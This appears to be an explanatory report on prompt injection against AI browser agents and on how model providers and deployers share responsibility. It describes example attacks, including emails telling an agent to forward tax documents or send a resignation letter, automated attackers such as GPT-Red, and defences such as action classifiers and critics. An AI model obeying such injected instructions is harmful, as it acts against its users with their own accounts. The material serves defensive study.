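# AI browser agents built and run by one firm: who answers for prompt injection

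## What is a browser agent, and who answers for what it does?

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates in a browser for a user, often inside accounts where the user is already logged in. People use browser agents to fill in forms, place orders or sort an inbox. Anthropic offers Claude in Chrome, Google builds Gemini into its Chrome browser, and the search company Perplexity makes the Comet browser. OpenAI closed its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in August 2026 and moved its functions into the ChatGPT app and a Chrome extension. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, rated browser agents among the most autonomous, partly because some give the user little chance to step in once a task has started.

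Nearly everything such an agent reads is third-party content, meaning content that neither the user nor the firm wrote, such as product reviews, advertisements, shared documents and incoming emails. Some people write such content to take control of the agent. Who has to stop them depends on how the product works internally.

### One request, from the user to the click

When a user types "summarise my unread email" into a browser agent, two pieces of software handle the request, the model and the harness. The harness feeds the model pages, gives it tools and carries out its actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who want the Claude model to operate a desktop, describes the loop between the two. A browser agent runs on much the same loop.

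The harness first sends the model the user's request, any standing instructions from the firm that built the product, and a list of possible actions: take a screenshot, click at a given point, type, scroll. The model has no connection to the browser and can only return output, in this case a request for a screenshot. The harness takes the screenshot and sends it back. The model then returns the coordinates of the first unread message, and the harness clicks there, captures the opened email and sends that image with the whole conversation so far. The cycle repeats without the user's involvement until the model returns a written summary instead of an action, or until the harness reaches a preset number of rounds. The model can also return several actions at once, and Anthropic warns developers that one such batch may complete a multi-step action. A harness that requires the user's confirmation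 therefore has to get it before each step of the batch.

One of the emails in the inbox may come from an attacker. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives almost exactly this example, in which the email tells the agent to ignore the user's request and forward tax documents to the attacker's address. The email has no effect until the user asks for the summary, when the harness opens it and passes its contents to the model along with the other emails. If the model follows the email's instructions, its next outputs are a search for the tax documents, a click on "Forward" and a typed address. The harness carries out these actions like any others unless someone has written a check into it. The user's own account then sends the documents, so the attacker doesn't need to break the browser or steal a password.

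Prompt injection is the placing of instructions in content the agent reads, to make it serve the attacker instead of the user. The user may have no way of noticing. In an example Anthropic gave in November 2025, white text that a person can't see contains instructions to forward every email with the word "confidential" before drafting the replies the user wanted. OpenAI trained a model to attack Atlas, and the model produced an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI used the attack to strengthen the product's defences.

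### Why the model cannot reliably tell a page from an instruction

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an ordinary form field and the database runs it. Engineers fixed SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. David C calls the model "inherently confusable" because it holds the user's privileges and an outsider can cause it to use them.

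Harnesses label whether text came from the user or a web page, but models seem to give those labels less weight than the text's style. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how models internally represent who is speaking, and found that injected text occupies the same region as the role it imitates. When the researchers planted passages that mimicked the model's own reasoning, 60% of the attacks succeeded against leading models, compared with near-zero baselines. The degree of role confusion predicted whether an attack would succeed before the model had produced any tokens.

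There is also a formal argument that training alone cannot finish the job. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider the best possible detector, one that looks at the model's internal representation of a piece of text and guesses whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both sources are equally likely, its error rate cannot fall below

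½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of representations differ: 0 if they have the same distribution, 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the best detector still errs 5% of the time. The error vanishes only at exactly 1, and at the model's input that cannot happen, because a word such as "you" gets the same representation whoever wrote it. For the deeper layers, where context has changed the representation, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap and do not derive it, which is probably the softest point in the argument. They add that a finite amount of training cannot certify behaviour over the infinitely many ways of encoding one message.

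The result rules out a guarantee, but it includes no estimate of how often real attacks work. It also does not apply to systems in which something outside the model has the final say. For example, a harness could block mail to any address the user has not approved. That would be a hard limit, a restriction in code that holds whatever the model decides.

Even separating instructions from data would not solve the problem. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, point out that honest emails are full of requests and approvals. For example, a colleague might ask for a travel refund and add that the department head has approved it. An agent that ignores every such statement can't be fooled by a false approval, but it also can't act on a real one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause, with one email in each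 pair claiming an authority the user had never granted. They then ran two classifiers, trained filters that judge whether content looks malicious, on the emails alone. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The test is hard for a filter that never sees what the user asked for, but many filters work under that condition. From these results, they argue informally that any fixed rule must either block some legitimate requests or let some forged ones through. An agent that could check the approval with the department head would avoid this problem, but the errand would take longer.

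OpenAI has come to a similar view. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the more effective attacks to social engineering, which manipulates people with plausible stories. It likens the filter's task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and recommends limiting what a deceived agent can do.

### What the browser stops protecting

Browser designers already assume that some websites are hostile, and browsers' main defence is the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or using another site's data. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) gives the standard example of a user who has an attacker's page open in one tab and a bank in another. The browser stops the attacker's page from reading or changing the bank's page, or accessing the cookies that keep the user logged in. The policy restricts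 websites but not the user, who can read a balance in one tab and type it into the other.

A browser agent works from the user's side of that line. It often has to, since a request to buy the ingredients of a recipe involves at least two sites. A page that could never reach the bank directly can therefore try to reach it through the agent. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that if the agent has access to both, the policy is only as strong as the agent's defences against injection. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, concedes much the same for Google, writing that an unrestricted agent, once compromised, effectively bypasses Site Isolation, one of the boundaries Chrome relies on to keep sites apart. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) calls the same-origin policy "irrelevant" once an injected assistant acts with the user's privileges.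 Brave makes a competing browser, and "irrelevant" is too strong for products that restrict which sites the agent can see.

### The ordinary split

Most agents combine the work of two firms. The model provider trains and supplies the model, and the deployer turns it into a product and offers it to users. Staufer and colleagues found that only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers run their own models, while most other agents depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini.

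As a provider, Anthropic asks deployers in its developer guides to isolate Claude from sensitive data, tell end users about the risks and obtain their consent. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) adds that the agent should pause for the user's approval before doing anything irreversible, which Anthropic ranks as the most effective single measure. It also says developers should withhold permissions the task does not need and log what the agent does. Anthropic itself trains Claude to resist injection and runs classifiers over what the model reads. In May 2026, however, those classifiers ran only for developers who used Anthropic's official tool. Deployers who had written their own screenshot and click functions went without them and had to fill in a form to express interest.

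The deployer can do little to change the model. *ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on injection in job-application screening, observes that the strongest evidence for separating instructions from data comes from retraining the model, which a team that rents a hosted model cannot do. Even so, developers often delegate security to the model through ambiguous prompts, or to end users who cannot fully assess the risk, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). The provider also depends on the deployer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, notes that firms building on a model need assurances from its provider, but the provider cannot fully foresee risks that appear only with a particular set of tools and settings.

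In the case of the forwarded tax documents, the provider can point to its guide, under which the product should have asked before sending anything. The deployer can reply that it bought a model trained to resist prompt injection. Both may be right, but the documents were still sent. Neither firm had argued that the model, the harness, the permissions and the user's habits were together safe enough for an inbox that anyone can write to.

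That is a responsibility gap, a risk that each party in a supply chain assumes another party is handling. The gap can exist even when every firm follows its own documents, because no document covers the combination. Staufer and colleagues describe this problem across the agent market. They write that documents about the model alone may give buyers and regulators false assurance, and that "no single entity bears clear responsibility". *Agents of Chaos* (2026) asks whether responsibility for a harmful act might lie with the agent that carried out the request or with the provider whose training left it susceptible, but does not try to settle the question.

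### Claims with limits and claims without

Safety engineers use a safety case to show that a whole system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case is a structured argument backed by evidence. It starts with a main claim, which the argument breaks into smaller claims. Evidence supports the smallest claims, and assumptions record what must be true for the steps to hold. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence used for AI, including behavioural tests, comparisons with other systems and explanations of the model's inner workings.

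*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a worked example whose top claim is that a coding agent at a firm called RobotCorp has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Under that claim, the paper lists "defeaters", findings that would undo a claim. It concludes only that someone could make this case once the specified controls and evidence exist, not that the agent is safe to deploy now.

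For the email agent, the top claim might set an upper limit on the chance that a hostile message causes private documents to leave the account in a given month. The argument would be that the model rarely follows injected text, the harness asks the user before sending mail, and the user reads the question before clicking yes. Usually one firm builds the model and another builds the harness, so each has the evidence for only one of the first two steps.

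The evidence about the model is usually an upper limit on its attack success rate in a particular test, meaning the share of attempted injections that make the agent do what the attacker wants. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a rate of 1.4% for the browser extension running Claude Opus 4.5, against an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Someone with the same attacker and environments could repeat the test, and Anthropic would have to explain any difference in the result.

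An unbounded claim, as used here, is a safety claim that must hold for a set of inputs no one can list, sample fairly or control. "No page on the web can hijack the agent" is an unbounded claim. No number of harmless pages can prove it, because a single bad one would refute it. New pages appear all the time, so no list is complete. No sample is fair, because attackers write their pages after seeing which earlier attempts failed, and a random draw from today's web would contain few of those pages. The firm also has no control over the people who write pages. OpenAI itself describes an "effectively unbounded surface area" of emails, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and arbitrary pages.

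Stating a safety case's main claim as a probability of harm does not remove the difficulty. Estimating that probability requires some idea of what the agent will encounter, so if RobotCorp's agent read arbitrary web pages, the safety case would still contain the unbounded claim, as an assumption behind the estimate.

No careful firm explicitly claims that its browser agent will resist every prompt injection. OpenAI says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and Anthropic says no browser agent is immune. Still, a user who leaves an agent unattended with a logged-in mailbox is relying on it to resist almost every attack.

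Several of the best-known browser agents come from integrated firms, which both provide the model and deploy the product, though how much each firm owns varies. One reading is that integration closes the responsibility gap, because a firm that trains the model and writes the harness has no one to pass the risk to. Staufer and colleagues allow that such a firm could in principle coordinate safety from the model through to the product. Another reading is that integration settles only who must make the safety claim. The claim itself remains unbounded, since it covers pages the firm did not write and will mostly never see.

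## Which parts of each product does its maker own?

A browser agent needs a model, a harness, a browser and a distribution channel. The browser stores the user's logins and isolates websites from one another. The distribution channel is the website, extension store or pre-installed software through which users get the product. A different firm can own each part. The table shows the owners in late 2026, except for Atlas, which is shown as it was before it closed. It also includes Opera Neon, a browser agent from the Norwegian company Opera, for contrast.

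| Product | Model | Harness | Browser | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Google | Google | Google | Google |
| ChatGPT Atlas (closed) | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT desktop app and cloud browser | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Chrome extension | OpenAI | OpenAI | Google | OpenAI's app and Google's extension store |
| Claude in Chrome | Anthropic | Anthropic | Google | Google's extension store |
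| Copilot in Edge | Not established | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Comet | Mostly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other suppliers | Perplexity | Perplexity | Perplexity and Samsung |
| Opera Neon | Outside suppliers | Opera | Opera | Opera |

The browser column is simplified, because Atlas, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon all use Chromium, the open-source project that Google leads and that also underlies Chrome. Google's engineers therefore maintain much of the code that isolates websites from each other in competitors' browsers.

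### Google and the guests in its browser

Google owns more of its product than the other makers do. It has put its Gemini model into Chrome (Fortune, 2025), and Parker's account of Chrome's agent shows that Google designs the harness too. Google also runs the Chrome Web Store, from which people install competing agents.

Claude in Chrome is one of those competitors. Anthropic is an integrated firm: it trains the model, writes the harness and runs the classifiers that screen web content and check the agent's actions. But the agent works inside Chrome, which its rival Google controls, and uses the user's existing Chrome logins. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announces the extension for every paid Claude plan, though Anthropic does not yet offer it on phones or on other Chromium browsers. The newsletter aicentral, in *Open Sesame!*, put the extension's downloads at more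 than seven million.

Google defines the broad browser permissions that OpenAI's Chrome extension uses, and OpenAI adds narrower rules of its own. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, a guide to using its Codex agent in Chrome, the browser may ask the user at installation to let the extension read and change all data on all websites, use the page debugger, manage downloads and read browsing history from every signed-in device. Under OpenAI's rules, Codex asks by default before it uses each new website, and the user can keep lists of allowed and blocked sites.

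OpenAI's code enforces those lists. If that code failed, the extension would still have Chrome's permission to read and change data on every site. Anthropic and OpenAI also don't control which other extensions a user installs in Chrome. According to aicentral, the security firm LayerX showed in May 2026 that another extension could give Claude instructions.

### Comet's rented models

Perplexity owns the Comet browser and its harness but pays other firms for most of the models. In October 2025 *Perplexity Comet*, a security assessment by United Nations University for its staff, listed versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the browser, along with Perplexity's own Sonar. *Perplexity AI*, a guide by the consultancy DataNorth, traces the February 2025 version of Sonar to Meta's Llama 3.3. Perplexity released Sonar 2 in April 2026. Comet itself came out on 9 July 2025 for subscribers to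 Perplexity's $200-a-month plan and some people on a waiting list, and became free on 2 October, according to PPC Land. Users download it from Perplexity's website, and Samsung preloads it on the Galaxy S26 phone.

It is harder to say which model controls the browser now, because Perplexity has moved browser control into another product. In February 2026 it launched Computer, an agent that sends different parts of a task to different models. Fortune (2026) counted 19 models, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 coordinating the work. VentureBeat reported that Computer's browser agent uses Comet's technology. By August, Comet subscribers were complaining that the browser agent now required Computer's paid credits. The AI Downside's *‘Comet Has Been Gutted’* (2026) collected these complaints from Reddit. That is a weak source on its own, but Cubbins (2026) reported the same change in September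 in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*.

The best guess is therefore that in late 2026 Perplexity's browser agent runs on a changing mix of rented models, perhaps still with a Claude model coordinating them. Perplexity's model list of 4 September, which DataNorth cites, included GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3. That list covers the models subscribers can choose for Perplexity in general, and the browser agent may use others. Users may not be able to find out which models it uses. The AI Downside quotes a subscriber who complained that Perplexity's web app had stopped showing which model prepared an answer.

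The ordinary split between provider and deployer therefore still applies to Comet. Switching between models makes testing harder, because a low attack success rate with one model is weak evidence about the next. But it also lets Perplexity replace a model that performs badly with another firm's, an option Anthropic lacks.

Based on evidence from Staufer and colleagues, Opera also rents its model, though they don't say whose model Neon uses.

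### What outsiders could find out about Comet

The AI Agent Index made Comet one of its three case studies. Staufer and colleagues grade autonomy by the user's role, from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only watches. They placed Comet at L4 to L5, the highest range in the Index. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI product, asked for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout, whereas Comet carried on without asking once the user had sent a request.

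The AI Agent Index is not quite consistent about how much control Comet's user keeps. The paper says users have no way to get involved during a task, while the online entry, *Comet*, says they can pause or stop the agent at any time. Both can be true if the user can halt the agent but not redirect it. Being able to halt it would help only a user who was watching and noticed what was going wrong.

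The researchers found no safety evaluation of Comet as an agent, no outside testing and no sandboxing (running the agent in a sealed-off environment to limit damage). Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, including a tool called BrowserSafe, but no test results for Comet. The online entry lists the model as "unsure".

In the Index, "None found" means that the researchers found nothing public, so Perplexity may have run tests that it never published. The researchers worked from documents, websites and product demos, and did not test the agents' behaviour themselves. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The Index stops at 31 December 2025, before Perplexity moved browser control into Computer.

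Comet was not unusual among browser agents. The Index has eight safety fields per product, and 24 of the 40 fields for its five browser agents had no public information. Only four of the 30 agents had a system card (a developer's published safety report) that covered the agent and not just the model: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from firms that own their models, so ownership seems to go with fuller disclosure, but size and regulatory attention could explain that just as well. None of the four cards was written for a product in the table above.

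Staufer and colleagues warn that the reliance of almost all 30 agents on GPT, Claude or Gemini creates single points of failure, because a price rise, an outage or a decline in one model's safety affects many products at once. They also see an advantage, since evaluators can concentrate on a few models. This helps less with prompt injection, because two products that share a model may still differ in whether the harness asks the user for confirmation before sending an email.

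### Edge and the missing model name

Microsoft added multi-step actions to its Edge browser in October 2025 as part of Copilot Mode. In its launch post, Microsoft (2025) promised that its security and privacy standards would back the feature. In May 2026, Microsoft retired the Copilot Mode name and began building Copilot's tools directly into Edge on desktop and mobile (Jungco, 2026, *Microsoft Retires ‘Copilot Mode’ as Edge Gets Built-In AI Tools*).

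Microsoft clearly owns the browser and the harness, and it ships Edge with Windows, but it is unclear whose model Edge's agent uses. A Microsoft product page from April 2026 advertised "AI tools and experiences created by Microsoft", which could be true whoever trained the model. Microsoft has long used OpenAI's models in its Copilot products and also trains its own. Among firms outside China, the Index names only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as running their own models. That would mean Microsoft rents its model, but the Microsoft product the Index examined was Copilot Studio, which businesses use to build agents. Until Microsoft's documents show whose model Edge's agent uses, Edge should not count as either fully integrated or rented.

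### The ten months of Atlas

OpenAI launched Atlas on macOS on 21 October 2025, with the agent available as a preview to paying users. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or reach other applications or the computer's file system. OpenAI's help page also said the agent could not access saved passwords or autofill data, as Futurism reported. The agent would pause on some sensitive sites, such as banks, to make sure the user was watching.

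Some of the safety evidence for Atlas came from a different product, ChatGPT agent. The Atlas launch post mentions thousands of hours of red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and refers readers to the ChatGPT agent system card. ChatGPT agent used a virtual browser on a computer that OpenAI hosted. Atlas put the agent in the user's own browser, where it could act through the user's logins, although OpenAI also offered a logged-out mode.

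OpenAI scheduled the announcement of Atlas's closure for 9 July 2026 and the shutdown for 9 August, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. The company was combining its tools in one desktop app. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, called the move more a reshuffle than a retreat from browsing. The article quoted OpenAI's James Sun, who credited lessons from Atlas users who "took a leap of faith on a new browser". Atlas no longer receives updates, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*.

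Its functions now sit in three places:

- The ChatGPT desktop app has a built-in browser with its own cookies and logins, separate from the user's Chrome profile.
- A cloud browser runs on OpenAI's servers and keeps working after the user has shut down the computer, with its own signed-in sessions, as Notebookcheck describes.
- The Chrome extension, which OpenAI had already launched in May, works in the user's regular Chrome profile with its open tabs and existing logins.

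A user who moves from Atlas to the extension also moves from OpenAI's browser to Google's.

Several of the earlier limits no longer apply. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the agent can start downloads, though it may ask before saving a file, and the browser supports extensions, autofill and password management. The guide does not specify whether the agent may use the stored passwords. A separate plugin lets ChatGPT operate other desktop applications, according to OpenAI's developer guide. Another OpenAI help page explains that websites can also offer the agent their own tools through a proposed standard called WebMCP. Those tools are another kind of third-party content. However, ChatGPT now asks by default before it uses a new website, a safeguard that OpenAI did not list when it launched Atlas.

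A company writing a safety case for Atlas in 2025 might have argued that a hostile page could not use the agent to put a file on an employee's computer, because the agent could not download anything. That is false for the desktop app, so the company would need a new argument based on ChatGPT's possible request for confirmation before saving a file. It would also need to measure attack success rates again, even if the model had stayed the same, because the harness and the permissions have changed.

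Other work probably carries over from one browser agent to the next. Attacks discovered in one can help train the model behind another, although OpenAI's 2025 post on hardening Atlas describes its security update as one for Atlas. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Atlas Shuts Down Aug. 9* advised companies to review security before migrating and to limit the new agent to the accounts and pages each task requires.

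OpenAI needed no other firm's agreement to make these changes. An integrated firm can replace the harness, the browser and the limits on the agent in one release. It also largely decides how long customers have to redo their safety arguments, and Atlas customers had roughly 30 days.

### Degrees of integration

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all integrated firms, but they differ in what they can fix alone. If a flaw in Gemini in Chrome lay partly in the model and partly in the way Chrome separates sites, Google could fix both parts. OpenAI can do much the same for its built-in and cloud browsers, apart from the Chromium code it may share with others. For their Chrome extensions, OpenAI and Anthropic can each retrain the model and add checks to the harness, but only Google can change Chrome's permissions.

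Microsoft controls everything around the model in Edge, including the operating system on most of the computers that run the browser. It is unclear whether Microsoft can also retrain the model.

Perplexity and Opera own only some parts of their products. According to Staufer and colleagues, Perplexity has direct access to the environment in which Comet runs, so it can block an action, ask the user or withhold a permission without anyone's help. But to make a rented model itself more resistant to prompt injection, Perplexity has to persuade the supplier, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are both suppliers and competitors.

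## What can a firm do when it controls both the model and the product?

In December 2025, after its own testing found a new class of prompt injection, OpenAI sent every Atlas user an update with a retrained agent model and stronger safeguards around it. The best argument for having one firm control both the model and the product is that it can find an attack, see why it worked and repair whichever part failed.

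### OpenAI's attacker

OpenAI found the attacks with a language model that it had trained to write them. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The process runs as follows:

1. The attacker model drafts an injection, such as an email for the user's inbox.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on a task in which the agent will come across that email.
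3. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's actions and its private reasoning.
4. The attacker revises the email in light of that record, and repeats the test several times before submitting a final version.
5. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent model against the attacker, giving priority to attacks that the current agent fails to resist.
6. OpenAI releases the retrained model to users.

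This process produced the email that made the agent resign on the user's behalf. For that attack to work, the agent had to open the email while preparing an out-of-office reply, drop the reply, write a resignation letter and send it to the chief executive. If the attacker received only the result that no letter was sent, it could not identify which step had failed. The agent's reasoning might show that it had identified the email as a trick, or that it had begun the letter and stopped before sending, and those failures call for different revisions to the email. OpenAI reported that its attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it used some strategies that neither human testers nor outside reports had found.

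OpenAI says it has three advantages over outside attackers: access to the inside of its models, knowledge of its own defences, and computing power. It does not show outsiders the agent's raw reasoning, so they have to guess why an attempt failed. Because it knows its own defences, it can also trace a successful attack to a gap in monitoring or in the model's standing instructions, and fix that instead of retraining. It uses its computing power for the simulated runs. When OpenAI sees a real attack on its users, it can feed the technique into the same process and look for variants.

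OpenAI's post includes no figure for how much the December update reduced successful attacks. It shows that the process can find and patch a serious flaw, but not how many similar flaws remained.

### GPT-Red

By July 2026 OpenAI had a stronger attacker, GPT-Red, which it used in training GPT-5.6. The paper *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called self-play, in which the attacker and a group of defending models train at the same time. The attacker earns a reward for a successful injection. A defender earns one for resisting the injection and completing the user's task, so it gains little by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find new ones. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow style of attack, so OpenAI trained it against many defenders.

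The rules keep the attacks realistic. GPT-Red can change only one piece of content that the agent will read, or a few unprotected files, and an attack that breaks the rules earns no reward. In the browser exercises, the defender works from screenshots, and GPT-Red can alter only a fixed region of the page, such as a banner advertisement or a comment box. OpenAI built many of the exercises by adapting ordinary tasks that it uses to train its production models. A deployer that rents a model does not have those tasks and probably could not afford the training, which took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model.

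GPT-Red can find attacks without access to the defender's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Wallace and colleagues give it a limited number of test runs, the user's latest message and the original content it may alter. Sometimes they also give it the full record of a run and the probabilities the defender assigned to each token. Finding attacks therefore requires a working copy of the agent, preferably with its reasoning visible. OpenAI needs the weights only at the next step, when it trains the defender.

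OpenAI has shown that its attacker, GPT-Red, can work on another firm's product, an AI agent from Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. According to OpenAI's research summary, *GPT-Red* (2026), the attacker received a description of the system and practised in a close simulation. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and testing of new safeguards was under way in July.

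In a copy of a public hacking contest, GPT-Red found working attacks in 84% of scenarios, against 13% for the human contestants. Some of that lead came from being able to test draft attacks on the target. An untrained GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans without such testing, and much better with it. Wallace and colleagues write that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. Anthropic made a stronger claim for humans in November 2025, writing that security researchers consistently outperformed automated systems at finding creative attacks. GPT-Red's results make that doubtful for scenarios someone has already written down, but a firm's own automated attacker can still miss the same attacks the firm does.

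GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that involve images, a known gap that matters for browser agents that work from screenshots. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in a test of coding agents by Trajectory Labs, GPT-5.6 Sol still followed some of the injections, and OpenAI's models showed higher attack success rates on browser tasks. However, Anthropic commissioned the test, and Trajectory Labs used its own connection to the browser, so the test did not include the safeguards in OpenAI's Chrome extension.

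The July results concern the model, which OpenAI can use in any of its products. Atlas also had safeguards in its harness, such as Safe Url, which checked whether the agent was about to send a third party something it had learned in the conversation, and if so asked the user or blocked the transfer. OpenAI said in March 2026 that this covered navigation in Atlas. The desktop app and the Chrome extension have that protection only if OpenAI built it into them too.

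### Anthropic's three layers

As of August 2026, Anthropic protects Claude in Chrome by training the model, screening what it reads and checking what it is about to do.

Anthropic trains Claude to resist prompt injection using a growing library of attacks from its automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. During reinforcement learning, it places injections in simulated web content and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply. Any new attack that succeeds against a current model joins the library. Anthropic then uses it to train later models and to improve the current model's safeguards, which can presumably be updated sooner.

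The screening relies on probes, small trained detectors that scan each page or email when the harness returns it to Claude. If a probe finds a likely injection, the harness adds a warning that Claude should treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. The content still reaches Claude, so the warning helps only if Claude acts on it.

The newest layer is a classifier that checks each action just before the harness carries it out. It lets Claude act without asking the user to approve every step, although users can return to manual approval. Anthropic took the mechanism from auto mode in Claude Code, its programming agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the content the agent has read so an injection cannot reach the classifier directly. It also removes Claude's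 own explanations, because a hijacked or overconfident agent might argue persuasively for a bad action.

Suppose a hostile email has caused Claude to try to forward tax documents. The classifier has the user's request for a summary of unread email and the agent's attempt to send files to an unfamiliar address. It can detect the mismatch without reading the hostile email. In Claude Code, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. It reasons at length only when that judgement is "block", to check for a false alarm. If the action is still blocked, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system asks the user how to proceed.

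The same design prevents the classifier from checking where the agent got its information. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that acts on a job number the user never mentioned. The classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. The problem would also arise if a user asked the agent to pay this month's invoices and an attacker had changed the account number on one of them, because the attempted payment would still match the user's request.

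Anthropic also found that in most of the misses it examined in Claude Code, the classifier recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Those misses came from an agent doing more than the user wanted, which Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch, so they are weaker evidence of how well it handles an attacker who imitates an approved task.

### Google's critic

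Google uses nearly the same design. In Gemini in Chrome, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic reviews each proposed action. According to Parker, it receives only a description of the action, never the unfiltered page. If the critic rejects the action, the planning model gets feedback and tries again. A classifier also checks every page for injections while the planning model is working.

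Google tests and fixes its browser agent entirely in-house. Its testers start with attacks written by security researchers, use language models to produce variations, and place the attacks on sealed-off malicious sites. They concentrate on routes that reach many people, such as social media posts and advertisements, and on lasting harms such as unauthorised payments or stolen passwords. They rerun the attacks as engineers change the product, to check whether a change has weakened a defence. Known attacks also go to the team that trains Gemini, and Chrome's automatic updates deliver fixes to users.

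Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, confirms that the critic and the automated testing were still part of Chrome's agent in August 2026. He writes that if an injection tries to hijack the agent, the critic "vetoes the action instantly". This overstates the critic's reliability, because the critic is a model and can misjudge an action. Parker had earlier described Google's defences more carefully, as a mix of fixed rules and probabilistic checks.

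### What two firms could do by contract

A separate provider and deployer could copy much of this. The table breaks the work into steps.

| Step | What it requires | Could two firms do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Search for attacks | A working copy of the agent | Yes |
| See why an attack failed | The agent's private reasoning | Only if the provider shares it |
| Retrain the model | Weights | Only the provider can |
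| Screen pages | The content the agent reads | Yes |
| Check actions | The user's request and the proposed action | Yes |
| Learn from real attacks | Records of real use | Only with shared records and users' permission |
| Release a fix | Control of the model and the harness | Yes, but both may have to act |

Firms already search for attacks on products they did not build. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) divided Comet into the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. The auditors then traced how the assistant's tools could carry private data from one to the other. The audit concerned the harness and did not require the weights of a rented model.

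Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shows how a contract can cover finding, fixing and retesting weaknesses. In a two-week pilot on Claude Code, Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that the action classifier had missed and kept a second set secret. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on the secret set. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to the second set because it never had it. An integrated firm that does all its own testing has to set up that separation internally.

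The repair depended on the product, however. Anthropic mainly gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public or private. In a browser, the equivalent might be whether the user has dealt with a website before. The harness would have that information, so a provider offering such a classifier to other firms would need those firms to send the information with each action.

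Some defences already work when one firm supplies the model and another builds the product. Anthropic screens content for injections through its API, which other firms' software uses to reach Claude. In August 2026 Claude Code users could also turn on auto mode through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, though Claude Code is Anthropic's own harness. Deployers that had written their own browser tools could not rely on the same screening in May, so the obstacle may have been Anthropic's choice of what to offer more than any technical limit.

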